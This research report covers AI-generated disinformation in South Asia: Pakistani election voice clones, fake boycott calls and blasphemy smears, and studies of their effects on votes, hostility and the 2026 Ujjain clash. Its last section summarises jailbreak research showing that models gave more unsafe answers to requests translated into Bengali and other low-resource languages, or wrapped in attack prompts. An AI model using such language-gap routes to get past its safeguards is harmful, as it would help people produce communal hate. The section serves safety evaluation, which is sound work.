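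Khan's team used ElevenLabs' voice-cloning software to turn his notes and scripts into speech, as Sloan (2024) reports in *Things are absolutely bonkers in Pakistan right now*. The party said Khan's lawyers had approved the audio, and Global Voices (2024) reports that the video carried a notice that it was AI-generated. VOA's *Pakistan’s Electoral Laboratory Shows the Drawbacks and Incentives of AI Technology* states that Khan and the party at first denied using AI, which is hard to reconcile with the notice.

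James Schwelmein, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told VOA that Khan's consent was important to the speech's legitimacy. His consent made the message his own, but didn't make it true. Malay Mail's *AI-generated party video has Khan claiming victory in Pakistan election* (2024) covers another AI speech, which the party released after the vote. The party used Khan's cloned voice to claim a two-thirds majority. Candidates loyal to Khan had won 93 of 264 seats, or 35%, according to Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani fact-checking organisation. The party alleged that officials had changed the results in 18 more seats, but those would have raised its share to 42%, still short of two-thirds.

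The quoted parts of both speeches are about rallies, turnout and the result, not religion.

### Fake calls for a boycott

On 7 February, the day before the vote, an audio clip spread on X in which Khan seemed to call the election commission "compromised" and announce a boycott. The clip's complaints were believable because PTI had lost the right to use its cricket-bat symbol on ballot papers and police had arrested many of its members. The party called the clip fake and urged supporters to vote.

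Soch Fact Check (2024) rated the audio "likely AI-generated" but could not test it independently. Logically Facts' *Imran Khan's PTI to boycott polls?* (2024) provides stronger evidence. Audio forensics specialist Tanmay Srivastava noticed a monotone delivery, mechanical "s" and "t" sounds, and background noise apparently added afterwards. A team at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur ran the clip through four detection models and also concluded that it was AI-generated, though Logically Facts doesn't report how accurate those models are on Urdu speech. Gandhi (2024), in *AI Voice Clone Of Imran Khan Falsely Claims He Is Boycotting Polls*, reached the same conclusion for BOOM.

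Other fakes showed PTI figures supporting the supposed boycott, and most of them reused real videos. On 1 February, the candidate Muhammad Basharat Raja posted a video complaining that the authorities were harassing the party. Soch Fact Check found that the fake kept his speech almost intact until 2 minutes 28 seconds, when the voice changed and announced a boycott on Khan's orders. Someone also replaced the audio on a video of Sher Afzal Marwat, a senior PTI politician, asking people to vote for a PTI candidate. A third video, of Khan's lawyer Naeem Panjutha, also appeared to be real footage with altered audio.

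The fake of Yasmin Rashid, who was running against former prime minister Nawaz Sharif while in police custody, was cruder. Its maker presented it as a leak from detention, but Soch Fact Check found that the picture was pixelated around the mouth and the voice did not match an earlier interview. A PTI media coordinator confirmed that Rashid had not made the statement.

Raja, Marwat and Rashid each appeared in the fakes to be following Khan's decision, and one caption claimed that five major candidates had already withdrawn. A voter who doubted the Khan recording could therefore find apparent confirmation from people who had access to him. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, reports that advertisements also carried AI voiceovers of PTI leaders calling for a boycott.

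Nobody has publicly identified who made the fakes. Observers told AFP, in a report published by NDTV, that the false boycott claims looked like attempts to reduce turnout. The authorities then suspended mobile phone and data services during voting, so some voters who had seen a fake would have struggled to check it. TikTok users also shared real footage from 2007 of Sharif promising a boycott, so PTI's opponents were not the only people spreading such claims.

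None of these fakes attacked a religious group. The Marwat fake opens with "In the name of God", but Pakistani politicians commonly begin speeches that way.

### A blasphemy accusation made by cutting

On 30 January 2024 Tahir Iqbal, a candidate for Nawaz Sharif's party, the PML-N, told a meeting in Chakwal district that "after God", Sharif was the person who could rescue Pakistan from its troubles. Somebody cut the speech to six seconds and removed the part about Pakistan's troubles, so Iqbal seemed to rank Sharif second only to God.

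An X user who identified himself in his profile as president of PTI's branch in Maryland, US, posted the clip. In the caption, he accused Iqbal of "crossing all limits of godlessness". Soch Fact Check found longer recordings from two angles and spoke to a journalist who had streamed the speech live. Iqbal denied the accusation in an interview and asked people to watch the whole speech.

The clip is a cheapfake. Iqbal said every word in it, and the accusation came from the caption. According to the Oversight Board's *Pakistan Political Candidate Accused of Blasphemy*, Meta told the Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, that it would have left a copy up on Instagram if the user had not added text alleging unbelief.

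Blasphemy accusations are dangerous even for powerful Muslims. In 2011 a bodyguard killed Salmaan Taseer, the governor of Punjab, who had sought to repeal the blasphemy law, and Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that few public officials have dared to criticise the law since. But the smear targeted a politician and his party, not a religious community. A video posted on X as a new fatwa forbidding Muslims to vote for the PML-N also targeted a party. It showed real religious scholars, but the clip was from 2017.

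### Claims about Ahmadis

Smears about Ahmadis came closer to targeting a community. On the eve of the vote, an X user posted an interview with Shireen Mazari, a former PTI minister, and claimed that it came from an Ahmadi television channel. According to the caption, Mazari had admitted that PTI had an agreement to put Ahmadis first if it returned to power. Soch Fact Check found that the interview was from Al Jazeera in 2019 and that somebody had covered the broadcaster's logo with that of the Rabwah Times. Mazari mentioned no agreement in the interview, and she had left PTI in May 2023. The clip had circulated with the same false claim in 2022.

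Pakistan's penal code forbids Ahmadis from "posing as a Muslim", and anyone standing for election as a Muslim must declare that Muhammad was the final prophet. Calling a Muslim candidate a secret Ahmadi therefore amounts to accusing them of a crime. It also puts them at risk of violence, because militants have killed and injured hundreds of Ahmadis in recent years, according to *Pakistan Denies Voting Rights to Religious Community*.

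Parties have little electoral reason to avoid such smears. Electoral law puts Ahmadis on a separate list of non-Muslim voters, and most of them don't vote, because registering would mean renouncing either their faith or their identity as Muslims. In Bangladesh, by contrast, parties had reason to seek Hindu votes.

The accusation also predated the AI tools. During by-elections in 2022, Minority Rights Group (2022) collected tweets that called Khan an Ahmadi and a "Jewish agent". Another tweet warned that people who voted for PTI would be called "Qadiani Nawaz", roughly "friend of the Qadianis". "Qadiani" is a derogatory word for Ahmadis.

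The post that abused Ahmadis most directly appeared on 21 February 2024, nearly two weeks after the vote. An account impersonating the PTI politician Salman Akram Raja called them infidels, and Raja replied from his real account that it was fake, according to Soch Fact Check. Unlike the Mazari post, which presented PTI as too friendly to Ahmadis, this one presented a PTI leader as hostile to them. It was only two short sentences, which a person or a language model could have written.

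| Item | How it was made | Religious content | Reported views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan announces a boycott | AI voice clone | None | 172,200 |
| Basharat Raja joins the boycott | Deepfake | None | Nearly 130,000 |
| Marwat joins the boycott | Deepfake | Opening invocation only | 597,800 (two posts) |
| Rashid joins the boycott | Deepfake | None | 143,000 |
| Iqbal ranks Sharif after God | Cheapfake | Accusation of blasphemy | 339,300 |
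| Mazari admits a deal with Ahmadis | Cheapfake | Accusation of favouring Ahmadis | 160,000 |
| Salman Akram Raja abuses Ahmadis | Text from a fake account | Abuse of Ahmadis | 296,800 |

These numbers cover only posts that fact-checkers or AFP found, mostly within days of posting, so they are minimums. They still suggest that religious smears could reach a large audience without AI, since the Iqbal post had about twice as many views as the post with Khan's cloned voice.

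### Fabricated evidence of blasphemy since the vote

Fabricated digital evidence is a serious problem in Pakistani blasphemy cases, though the documented examples have no clear connection to AI or elections. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Digital Blasphemy Cases Are Entrapping Pakistan's Most Vulnerable Communities* (2026) describes a "blasphemy business" in which criminal networks use doctored screenshots, planted images or false witnesses to accuse people, then demand money to end the case.

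In Rawalpindi, a person posing as a recruiter sent a young job-seeker a sexual image overlaid with Islamic scripture, then claimed it was a mistake and insisted that the job-seeker send it back. When he arrived for a job interview days later, four men beat him, took his phone and handed him to the authorities. Proof that the image was AI-made would not necessarily have cleared him, because he had still sent it.

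Other cases depend on who sent or posted the material. Shagufta Kiran, a Christian, forwarded a similar image on WhatsApp and, according to the Center, did not know what it contained. Prosecutors charged her under the penal code and Pakistan's cybercrime law, and a court sentenced her to death in September 2024. In December 2025, however, the Lahore High Court's Rawalpindi bench acquitted six people whom a lower court had sentenced to death or life imprisonment, finding no credible link between them and the online material.

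CLAAS, a charity that supports Christians in Pakistan, has reported two blasphemy cases in which people questioned whether the account involved belonged to the accused. In September 2025 police in Lahore opened a case against a young Christian, Asher Rasheed Bhatti, over sketches on a Facebook account in his name. *Christian Youth in Lahore Accused of Blasphemy* (2025) reports that a counter-complaint alleged the account was fake. In August 2026 police in Gujranwala district arrested Amir Masih, a labourer, over a video that allegedly compared Jesus with Muhammad. *Two Christian Men Arrested in Separate Blasphemy Cases in Pakistan* reports that people familiar with the case questioned whether the account was his. A month earlier, officials had told a Senate committee that most of the 333 blasphemy cases opened in four provinces over five years were fabrications.

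The Center warns that convincing AI images will make it easier to fabricate evidence, but cites no case that used one. Investigators might not detect such an image. Officers of the Federal Investigation Agency have allegedly registered complaints based on screenshots without forensic checks. According to the EUAA, police can also arrest a blasphemy suspect without a magistrate's permission, so someone can be jailed over a fake before any expert examines it.

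None of this evidence covers the by-elections and regional elections of 2025 and 2026. AI tools had improved greatly by then, so the findings from February 2024 are a poor guide to those campaigns.

### Why no AI case is known

Lack of technical skill is not a good explanation for what happened in 2024. Whoever altered Basharat Raja's speech to include a boycott announcement could have added a blasphemous sentence instead.

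The risk to the forger may have mattered more. Someone who fakes blasphemous speech must write and publish the blasphemy themselves, and could face the same death penalty as the supposed speaker. Someone who shares a trimmed clip can claim to be quoting a politician. So cheapfakes were probably safer as well as easier, though nobody has interviewed Pakistani forgers about this.

Monitoring was also thin. The Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani advocacy group, analysed 225 posts from November 2023 to March 2024. It classed 163 as gendered disinformation, according to *DRF’s report records rampant harmful content spread on platforms* (2024), which also describes deepfakes of female politicians and journalists. The other 62 covered hate speech, generative AI and every other kind of disinformation. The foundation's summary lists 13 posts against ethnic, indigenous and transgender communities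 but gives no figure for religious minorities. A collection this small could easily have missed AI attacks on religious minorities.

Language widens the gap. Before the election, Khalid warned in *Election Illusions* that monitoring would take considerable resources because people post so much in local languages. The captions and speeches that Soch Fact Check transcribed in these cases were in Urdu, the first language of only a small minority of Pakistanis. A voice clone in Punjabi, Sindhi or Pashto that stayed in local WhatsApp groups would have been much less likely to reach a fact-checker. Pakistan also has no known counterpart to Chauchard and Garimella's study of donated WhatsApp messages in Uttar Pradesh.

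Fact-checkers' fear of repeating blasphemy could also keep cases hidden, but the evidence for this is weaker. Soch Fact Check quoted the accusation against Iqbal in full and translated the abuse of Ahmadis, though it was able to show that Iqbal's words were harmless in context. To debunk a deepfake containing truly blasphemous words, a fact-checker would have to describe or link to material that is illegal to publish, and might reasonably decide not to.

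These explanations apply differently to famous and obscure targets. If a widely shared AI clip had shown a well-known candidate blaspheming, the candidate would almost certainly have denied it publicly, as Iqbal did, so there probably was no such clip. But a fake image of a Christian labourer or an Ahmadi shopkeeper could have stayed in a neighbourhood group or a police file, and the available monitoring would probably have missed it.

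## Does this material change votes, deepen hostility or lead to violence?

No published study shows that AI-generated communal material changed the result of a South Asian election. The evidence that it deepens hostility is better, but it comes from experiments that used ordinary misinformation or took place outside the region. The closest thing to a documented case of AI-driven violence is a September 2026 clash at a mosque in Ujjain, India, that police blamed partly on AI videos.

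### Votes

To show that a video changed votes, researchers would have to compare people who saw it with similar people who did not, ideally choosing at random who sees it. View counts don't measure this effect. The Assam BJP's video of a future without the party had nearly 5 million views, but some viewers lived outside Assam, some already supported the BJP and others were probably appalled. Comments don't measure it either, because the people who write them are a small, self-selected group. For example, the Bangladeshi viewer who called an invented Jamaat supporter "little sister" may already have been a Jamaat voter.

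An election result can't show whether AI changed votes either. In 2026 the BJP won 208 of West Bengal's 294 seats after posting AI videos of Muslim mobs and an "Evil Queen", but the losing party had used AI about as often in Bellingcat's December sample. A majority takes 148 seats, so AI would have had to win the BJP at least 61 of its seats to determine who governed. That is possible, since a small statewide swing can flip dozens of close seats. But Modi's rallies, years of argument about migration and voters' opinions of the party that had governed since 2011 could also have affected the result, and the seat count doesn't separate their effects from that of the videos.

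Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that people have greatly overestimated AI's influence on elections. Their main reason is that campaigns of any kind rarely change minds. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments on American campaigns, which found that contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. When researchers removed political advertisements from some Facebook and Instagram users' feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election, they found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

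Simon and Altay add that a fake has to be seen before it can persuade anyone, and voters already receive more political messages than they can absorb. The low viral spread of AI images in Uttar Pradesh fits this argument. Simon and Altay also think demand matters more than supply, because people who want false stories that suit their views can already find plenty, so an easier way of making them adds little.

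Much of this evidence comes from the United States, and some of the reasoning works differently in India. Simon and Altay argue in *Generative AI and elections*, a shorter version of the paper, that a source's credibility matters more than the quality of its pictures, and that people rely on a few trusted sources that have reason not to mislead them. But in Assam the source was the governing party's official account, which its supporters presumably trust. Hindu nationalist news outlets also made and spread anti-Muslim AI images. By this reasoning, such material should have more influence than an anonymous deepfake. Simon and Altay also accept that AI content could have a stronger effect where voters have little other information.

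Their review of AI persuasion is also dated. It relies partly on tests of written messages from GPT-4, so it can't show what newer models can do in a conversation with a voter.

Critics of the sceptical view can point to close contests, where an effect too small for most studies to detect could still matter. If 1,000 votes separate two candidates, 501 people switching sides would change the winner. A campaign can also affect the result by changing who turns out. Simon and Altay themselves cite an eight-month online campaign aimed at 2 million American voters that produced small differences in turnout. The fake boycott calls in Pakistan seemed designed to keep people from voting.

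Repetition is another reason for caution. The Diplomat's *Manufacturing Islamophobia on WhatsApp in India* (2019) quotes research in which people who had already read false stories were more likely to think they had also heard them elsewhere. A voter who sees twenty AI videos about infiltrators might therefore remember the claim as one that many sources had reported. An experiment that shows each participant one video would miss this effect. However, nobody has traced this effect on belief through to votes.

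*Preaching to the converted*, the closest Indian experiment, measured policy preferences and beliefs by including a campaign message in a representative post-election survey. According to the appendix, some respondents saw a BJP message alleging favouritism towards Muslims, while others saw an ISF message alleging favouritism towards Hindus. Each message also had a version with a correction, and a control group saw neither message. Messages that work through religious identity should also win over people who don't support the party, while those that work through party loyalty should move only its existing supporters. The paper's title suggests the second outcome. A party would gain few new voters that way, although its supporters may become keener to vote.

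### Hostility

To show that communal material deepens hostility, researchers need to measure how people feel about the other community with and without exposure to the material, then ask again later to see whether any difference lasts.

*Misinformation, Narratives, and Intergroup Attitudes* reports an experiment in West Bengal after the 2021 state election. Researchers showed respondents a false message that played on a divide between communities and presented the other group as a threat. They randomly chose whether to ask each person about their attitudes before or after the message. People who answered afterwards expressed more hostility towards the group it targeted. Because the timing was random, the message probably caused the difference. But the experiment can't show whether the hostility lasted, since people saw the message and answered in the same survey, and the message did not involve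 AI.

The best evidence on AI pictures comes from outside South Asia. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) reports four studies in which online participants saw six AI-generated images and then answered a question designed to reveal bias. In one study, the stereotyped images, made with Stable Diffusion XL, all showed bearded Middle Eastern men. Each study also had a control group of 135 people who answered the question without seeing any images. People who saw stereotyped images showed more bias than the control group on three of the four questions. More varied images reduced bias on all four.

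It made no significant difference whether the researchers told participants that AI or an artist had made the pictures. Neither group was told the pictures were photographs, so the pictures influenced people who had no reason to think they were real. This matters for AI illustrations of Muslim crowds, because few viewers mistake them for photographs. But the experiment used faces without any hateful message, and participants' answers right after seeing six pictures are weak evidence of how they will treat a neighbour a month later.

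Attitudes towards Muslims in India can also improve after fairly brief contact. *Reducing Prejudice and Support for Religious Nationalism Through Conversations on WhatsApp* reports an experiment in which researchers paired strangers for short, casual chats. According to Majumdar's summary, Hindus who had talked to a Muslim scored 0.415 higher one day later on the study's measure of feelings about Muslims than Hindus who had talked to another Hindu (n = 795). After two weeks the gap was 0.242, more than half its original size (n = 742). These results make it harder to argue that prejudice is too fixed for online messages to affect. But a conversation with a real person is very different from a video, and nobody has run the same test with weeks of AI propaganda.

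Hostile material may also have effects in Bangladesh. Zobaida Nasreen, an anthropologist at Dhaka University, told Bellingcat that viral videos of the BJP's anti-Muslim rhetoric spread quickly there and can set off a nationalist backlash. Mohammed Zeeshan, an international affairs expert, said that Bangladeshi Hindus suffered most from this resentment. If they are right, a video made to win votes in Assam could endanger Hindus in Bangladesh, even though its makers claim to defend Hindus. Neither offered a measurement, and it would be hard to separate the effect of the videos from the effects of the deportations and the politicians' speeches.

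### Why realism may hardly matter

Joyojeet Pal, a professor at the University of Michigan, told Bellingcat that Indian politicians had stopped caring whether AI images looked real. His argument was about what voters want from these images. Viewers who already believe that infiltrators are taking over Assam don't need proof, but a video gives them a vivid version of the belief and something to share with people who agree. Pal said that AI is "helping cement polarised opinions" in this way.

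Simon and Altay also think that realism matters little, but they conclude from this that AI changes little. They differ from Pal on whether strengthening an opinion counts as an effect. A stronger opinion wouldn't show up in a study that counts people who switch parties, but it could still matter if it makes supporters more willing to vote, or to accept the deportation of people who can't prove their citizenship. Pal's account is plausible, and the experiment with AI faces gives it some support, but Pal offered Bellingcat no data on whether opinions had hardened. To test the idea, researchers would have to follow people who already held the belief and vary how much of this material they saw.

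An older study of WhatsApp, reported by HuffPost India, similarly found that misinformation in India spread "largely due to prejudice and ideology" and less because people were ignorant or unused to digital technology. Most users based their trust on ideological, family and communal ties.

If Pal is right, measures that only tell viewers what is fake, such as AI labels and fact-checks, will do little about much of this material. Bharat Nayak, a disinformation researcher, told Bellingcat that viewers can at least ask when and where recycled footage was filmed, while an AI video can spread hate without any such context. Removing posts for hate speech and arranging conversations between Hindus and Muslims don't depend on anyone having been deceived.

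### Teaching people to recognise falsehoods

A large school trial in Bihar, one of India's poorest states, shows that teaching can make people better at recognising false claims. Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues ran the trial with a state government agency and reported it in *Countering Misinformation Early*. It involved more than 13,500 students aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages. Some took a four-month classroom course on health misinformation, which taught them to check claims and tried to change what they considered normal to believe and share. Simon Chauchard, who co-wrote the WhatsApp study of AI images, was one of the researchers.

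Students offered the course became significantly better at telling true health information from false, and relied more on scientific sources and less on unreliable news. The effects were still there four months later and extended to political misinformation, which the course had not covered. The students' parents improved too, apparently because the students passed on what they had learned. The researchers compared everyone offered the course, whether or not they attended, with everyone in the comparison group, so the result isn't just due to keener students being more likely to attend.

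The course covered health claims but also helped students recognise false political claims, which suggests that prejudice is not the only reason people believe falsehoods. However, teenagers may have looser political loyalties than adults, and the trial tested whether students could recognise false claims, not whether they felt less hostile to another religion. The course would probably help more with an invented report of a ricin plot than with a cartoon of Muslims as snakes.

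Expanding the programme would also be difficult. Schoenberger reports concerns that governments may not want to teach such a course if their own politicians benefit from misinformation, and that it can't reach adults who have left school.

### Violence: the Ujjain clashes

To prove that a video led to violence, investigators would have to show that it circulated beforehand, that people in the crowd had seen it, and that without it they would have stayed away or remained peaceful. Zenith Khan, a data analyst at the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, told Bellingcat that AI propaganda depends on good timing, especially when "people are emotionally charged". Emotions were high in Ujjain, in the state of Madhya Pradesh, in late September 2026.

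Officials in Ujjain were widening roads for the Simhastha, a Hindu festival due in 2028, and wanted to remove part of the Shahi Masjid, a historic mosque. The administration said the mosque committee had agreed, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026). Members of the Muslim community took down part of the mosque themselves, but other groups objected, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Protests Erupt in Ujjain as Demolition Work in Part of Shahi Masjid* (2026).

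Nai Dunia's *उज्जैन में अफवाहों से फैला उपद्रव* (2026) gives the police version of what happened next. On Sunday 27 September, one man used Instagram to call people to a nearby square. In a video on another account, people were asked to come to the mosque at two in the morning. They began gathering there that night. More came at about eight on Monday morning, when news spread that work was starting. Another man posted a video saying police had arrived with an excavator and telling everyone to hurry to the mosque. The crowd pushed past barricades, and some people threw stones.

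Police used tear gas and charged the crowd with canes. *Ujjain Tense After Mosque Demolition Drive; 10 Booked, 2,500 Police Deployed* (Mehta, 2026) reports that six policemen were hurt. None of the news reports mentions a death or gives a figure for injured protesters. Nai Dunia reported that by 1 October police had accused 34 people, arrested 24 and got more than 100 Instagram and Facebook accounts and pages blocked.

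Police accuse some of the account holders of using AI to make and spread fake videos. They also say that posts falsely claimed officials were demolishing the whole mosque and compared this with the destruction of the Babri mosque in Ayodhya. Jagran reports both allegations but doesn't say that an AI video showed the mosque being demolished. *How AI Was Misused To Create Communal Clashes* (Kumar, 2026), published on a site that mainly covers films, says one did, but it names no official and cites no forensic test. Nai Dunia and Jagran don't report a test either, and on 1 October police were still trying to find out who had made the inflammatory material. The use of AI is therefore a police allegation, and what the video showed remains unconfirmed.

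Even if police are right about AI, it may not have caused the clash. The posts that most directly called people out gave a time, a place or news of an excavator, none of which needed AI. People also had a real grievance, because workers were removing part of a mosque. Accounts differ on how much they would remove. District officials described a piece about 9 feet by 4, or 36 square feet, while Batta (2026), in *Ujjain Shahi Masjid Minar Removal*, gives 160 square feet, including a minaret and a prayer room. Blaming fake videos suits the authorities, since it draws attention away from their own decision. Most likely, online posts enlarged a protest that was already under way, and any AI videos were a small part of those posts.

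On 1 October part of the 120-foot minaret fell on the mosque during the work and damaged it. Nobody was hurt. The district's chief administrator called it an accident and asked people to ignore rumours. Amar Ujala reports that Arif Masood, a Congress legislator, demanded an impartial investigation and said police should arrest people only on the basis of CCTV footage. After the collapse, the claim that officials were destroying the whole mosque was still false but harder to dismiss.

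No state or national election was near in Madhya Pradesh, which last elected its assembly in 2023 and is due to vote again in late 2028. The Ujjain case is therefore evidence about how communal rumours spread, not about campaigning. It also shows a limit to Pal's argument, because whether officials were removing a corner of the mosque or all of it was a question of fact, and a quick, credible answer might have kept some people at home.

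### Harm to the women depicted

AI images can also harm the people they show, whether or not they change anyone's politics. Samreen Ayoub, a freelance model from Indian-administered Kashmir, was stunned when a friend sent her a clip that was circulating on Instagram, according to an Al Jazeera report excerpted by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate.

The Center's collection of anti-Muslim AI images includes fabricated pornography of journalists and activists. Engagement totals are a poor measure of the harm such pictures cause. A woman shown in one can be humiliated and threatened even if every viewer knows it is fake, and a few hundred views may be enough if the viewers include her family, colleagues or neighbours.

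Other images in the collection show invented women in religious dress, often paired with a man whose appearance marks him as Hindu. These images present Muslim women in general as sexual trophies, though they don't expose a particular woman. Zenith Khan, who co-wrote the study, told Al Jazeera that generative AI lets people turn such fantasies into pictures quickly and for free. Before these tools, people needed editing skills or a real photograph to alter to make a realistic image of this kind.

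## Do AI models refuse hateful requests as reliably in South Asian languages as in English?

It depends on the model, and language matters less than it used to. In 2023, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to about 1% of harmful requests in English and 13% in Bengali. By 2026, some models were safer in Bengali than in English on the same requests, although the main South Asian benchmarks left out Assamese, Sindhi and Pashto. Language explains little of India's anti-Muslim AI imagery. In 2024, popular image generators accepted most of an Indian newsroom's test requests for such pictures, and the example requests it published were in English.

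### How models learn to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection, much of it from the web. It picks up the languages that are common enough there, including how to write insults and threats in them. Safety training then teaches it to refuse harmful requests. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) describes the usual steps. People judge which answers to risky requests are acceptable, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the company adjusts the language model until its answers score well with the second model. Testers then try to provoke harmful answers so that the company can fix the weaknesses they find.

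Most safety training examples are in English. Human judgments are expensive because fluent speakers have to read and compare the answers, and researchers often start from existing English collections. *IndicGuard* (2026), which introduces a safety dataset for Indian languages, describes a shortage of safety data for languages with nearly a billion speakers. A model can therefore become fluent in Bengali from web pages without seeing a Bengali example of a request it should refuse.

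*MPO* (2025) measured one effect of this imbalance using 100 safety questions machine-translated from an English dataset. It calculated how strongly each of three models favoured a safe answer over an unsafe one. The preference was weaker in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or speech available for training.

### How refusal carries over

Models refuse many requests in languages that their safety training barely covered. Behaviour learned mainly in one language can carry over to others, which is called cross-lingual transfer. This can happen because a model represents a sentence and its translation in similar ways internally, so a refusal learned from a request in English can also apply to the same request in Bengali.

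A model represents each request internally as a long list of numbers. Researchers subtract the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get what they call a refusal direction, and strengthening it makes the model refuse more. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang et al., 2025) compared these directions in 14 languages and found them nearly parallel. But the model separated harmful requests from harmless ones less cleanly outside English, so harmful requests in other languages did not always trigger its refusal mechanism, even though the mechanism itself worked.

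Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested one model from the Chinese company Alibaba in languages with less data. The model failed to refuse 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Strengthening the English refusal direction inside the model reduced failures in all three other languages, to 1% in Belarusian but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik, the two with the least data.

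These figures count any response other than a refusal as a failure, even nonsense. A separate measure for Belarusian put successful attacks at 16%, so the true rates of harmful help in Bashkir and Tajik may also be well below the figures above.

Safety training in the language itself can help. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, trained ChatGPT on 500 examples across ten languages, including Bengali. The average share of its responses that were unsafe in the nine languages other than English fell from 10% to 4%. *The Language Barrier* (2024), however, reports little or no improvement from safety training in low-resource languages. The results may differ because of how well each model already handled the languages, since examples of refusals can't improve a model much if it barely handles the language they are written in.

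### Measuring the language gap

The language gap is a model's unsafe-response rate in a given language minus its rate in English on the same requests. If a model answers 13% of harmful requests unsafely in Bengali and 1% in English, the gap is 12 percentage points. The comparison is needed because a model that is unsafe in Bengali may be just as unsafe in English.

A low rate of unsafe answers can also mean that the model didn't understand the requests. Deng and colleagues tested Vicuna, an early model without specific safety training, which answered 57% of harmful requests unsafely in English and 23% in Bengali. But 75% of its Bengali answers were irrelevant or incoherent, so the lower rate doesn't show that it was safer in Bengali. Counting only refusals can have the opposite effect and make a model look less safe than it is. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) cites research in which models refused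 less often in low-resource languages but sometimes produced incoherent text instead of usable harmful advice.

Poor translation can change the meaning of a request. Yong and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes interpreted a translated request for a computer script as a request for a play script. An answer about theatre is harmless, but it doesn't show that safety training worked. Such errors seem to change average results only slightly. When Deng and colleagues replaced human translations with machine translations, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate rose only from 10.2% to 11.2%.

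Most recent studies also use an AI model to judge the answers, and the judge may be weak in the same languages. In *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), GPT-4o judged the answers and bilingual annotators checked a sample. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.69 in Hindi, 0.67 in Bengali, 0.65 in Urdu and 0.57 in Nepali. Among 400 answers the researchers examined for errors, GPT-4o had labelled 33 unsafe ones as safe and 15 harmless ones as unsafe. If that sample is typical, the benchmark understates the unsafe rate by about 4.5 percentage points. A judge that misses more unsafe answers in Nepali than in English would make the language gap look smaller than it is.

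### Hindi and Bengali in 2023

Two teams published the first widely cited results within weeks of each other. Yong and colleagues machine-translated 520 harmful requests and judged GPT-4's answers themselves. Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 requests and used GPT-4 as the judge.

| Study | Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
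| Yong and colleagues | GPT-4 | 0.96% | 6.54% | 13.27% | Hindi 5.6, Bengali 12.3 |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-4 | 0.95% | Not in the main test | 12.7% | Bengali 11.8 |
| Deng and colleagues | ChatGPT | 0.63% | Not in the main test | 28.25% | Bengali 27.6 |

The two GPT-4 results for Bengali are almost identical even though the requests, translators and judges were different, so they are convincing evidence about that version of the model.

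The teams classified the languages differently. Yong and colleagues grouped languages by how much data was available for each, and counted Hindi as high-resource and Bengali as mid-resource. Deng and colleagues used each language's share of a large web archive. They put Hindi in the middle group and both Bengali and Urdu, with less than 0.1% of the archive each, in the lowest. Yong and colleagues' conclusion that the weakness mainly affects low-resource languages therefore doesn't include Bengali, although GPT-4 failed about 14 times as often in Bengali as in English. Their low-resource group included Zulu, which had a failure rate of 53%.

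Language mattered less when users tried to defeat the safeguards. Deng and colleagues repeated their test with a well-known attack prompt, written in English, added to each request. GPT-4's rate of unsafe responses rose to 28% in English and 38% in Bengali, and ChatGPT's rose to 72% and 83%. GPT-4's rate was therefore only 1.4 times as high in Bengali as in English, compared with 13 times as high for plain requests. The ratio under attack better describes propagandists' use, while the ratio for plain requests better describes the risk to an ordinary Bengali speaker who asks about something dangerous.

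### The same requests in 2026

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on the requests from Deng and colleagues' study. It collected 1.9 million answers in ten languages, including Bengali. English had the highest rate of unsafe answers overall.

The reversal was strongest in xAI's Grok, which answered 22.0% of requests unsafely in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Only about 2% of the Grok answers that the researchers checked showed a failure to understand the request, so incomprehension doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models generally followed the older pattern and were safer in English.

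Zhang and colleagues report that 22 of 61 model configurations were most vulnerable in English. Most configurations were repeats of the same models at different randomness settings, up to four per model, so the 22 come from only six or seven models. These include all the Grok models and the only DeepSeek model tested. The test requests had been public in both English and Bengali since 2023, so companies may have trained their models to refuse them. The results show that a large gap between Bengali and English is no longer inevitable, but new requests might produce a less favourable result.

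The researchers also used a statistical model to separate the reasons for failure. In it, the chance of a safe answer depends on the AI model's general robustness, the difficulty of the request, the difficulty of the language, and whether that request is unusually hard or easy to refuse in that language. Requests that were unusually hard to refuse in one language were mostly about physical harms such as theft and weapons, so insults and incitement may be less affected. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in these language-specific differences, although a few severe mistranslations produced some of the largest ones.

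### What the South Asian benchmarks add

Unlike those requests, the 500 in *IndicSafe* were written with South Asia in mind, by a team with regional expertise. Forty-five involve religious hatred or provocation. Native speakers translated the requests from English into 12 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Urdu, Punjabi and Nepali, and Pattnayak and Chowdhuri then tested ten models on them.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
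|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.6% | 27.1% |
| Llama 4 | 5.3% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.7% | 16.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.5% | 35.3% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 49.5% | 16.0% |

These are averages over all 12 languages. The published tables don't give an unsafe rate for English, so they can't be used to calculate the gap between English and the other languages. The averages also can't be compared directly with the 2023 figures, because the judge counted false statements as unsafe and a quarter of the requests were harmless. The share of answers rated safe varied much more between models, from 5% to 84%, than between languages for any single model.

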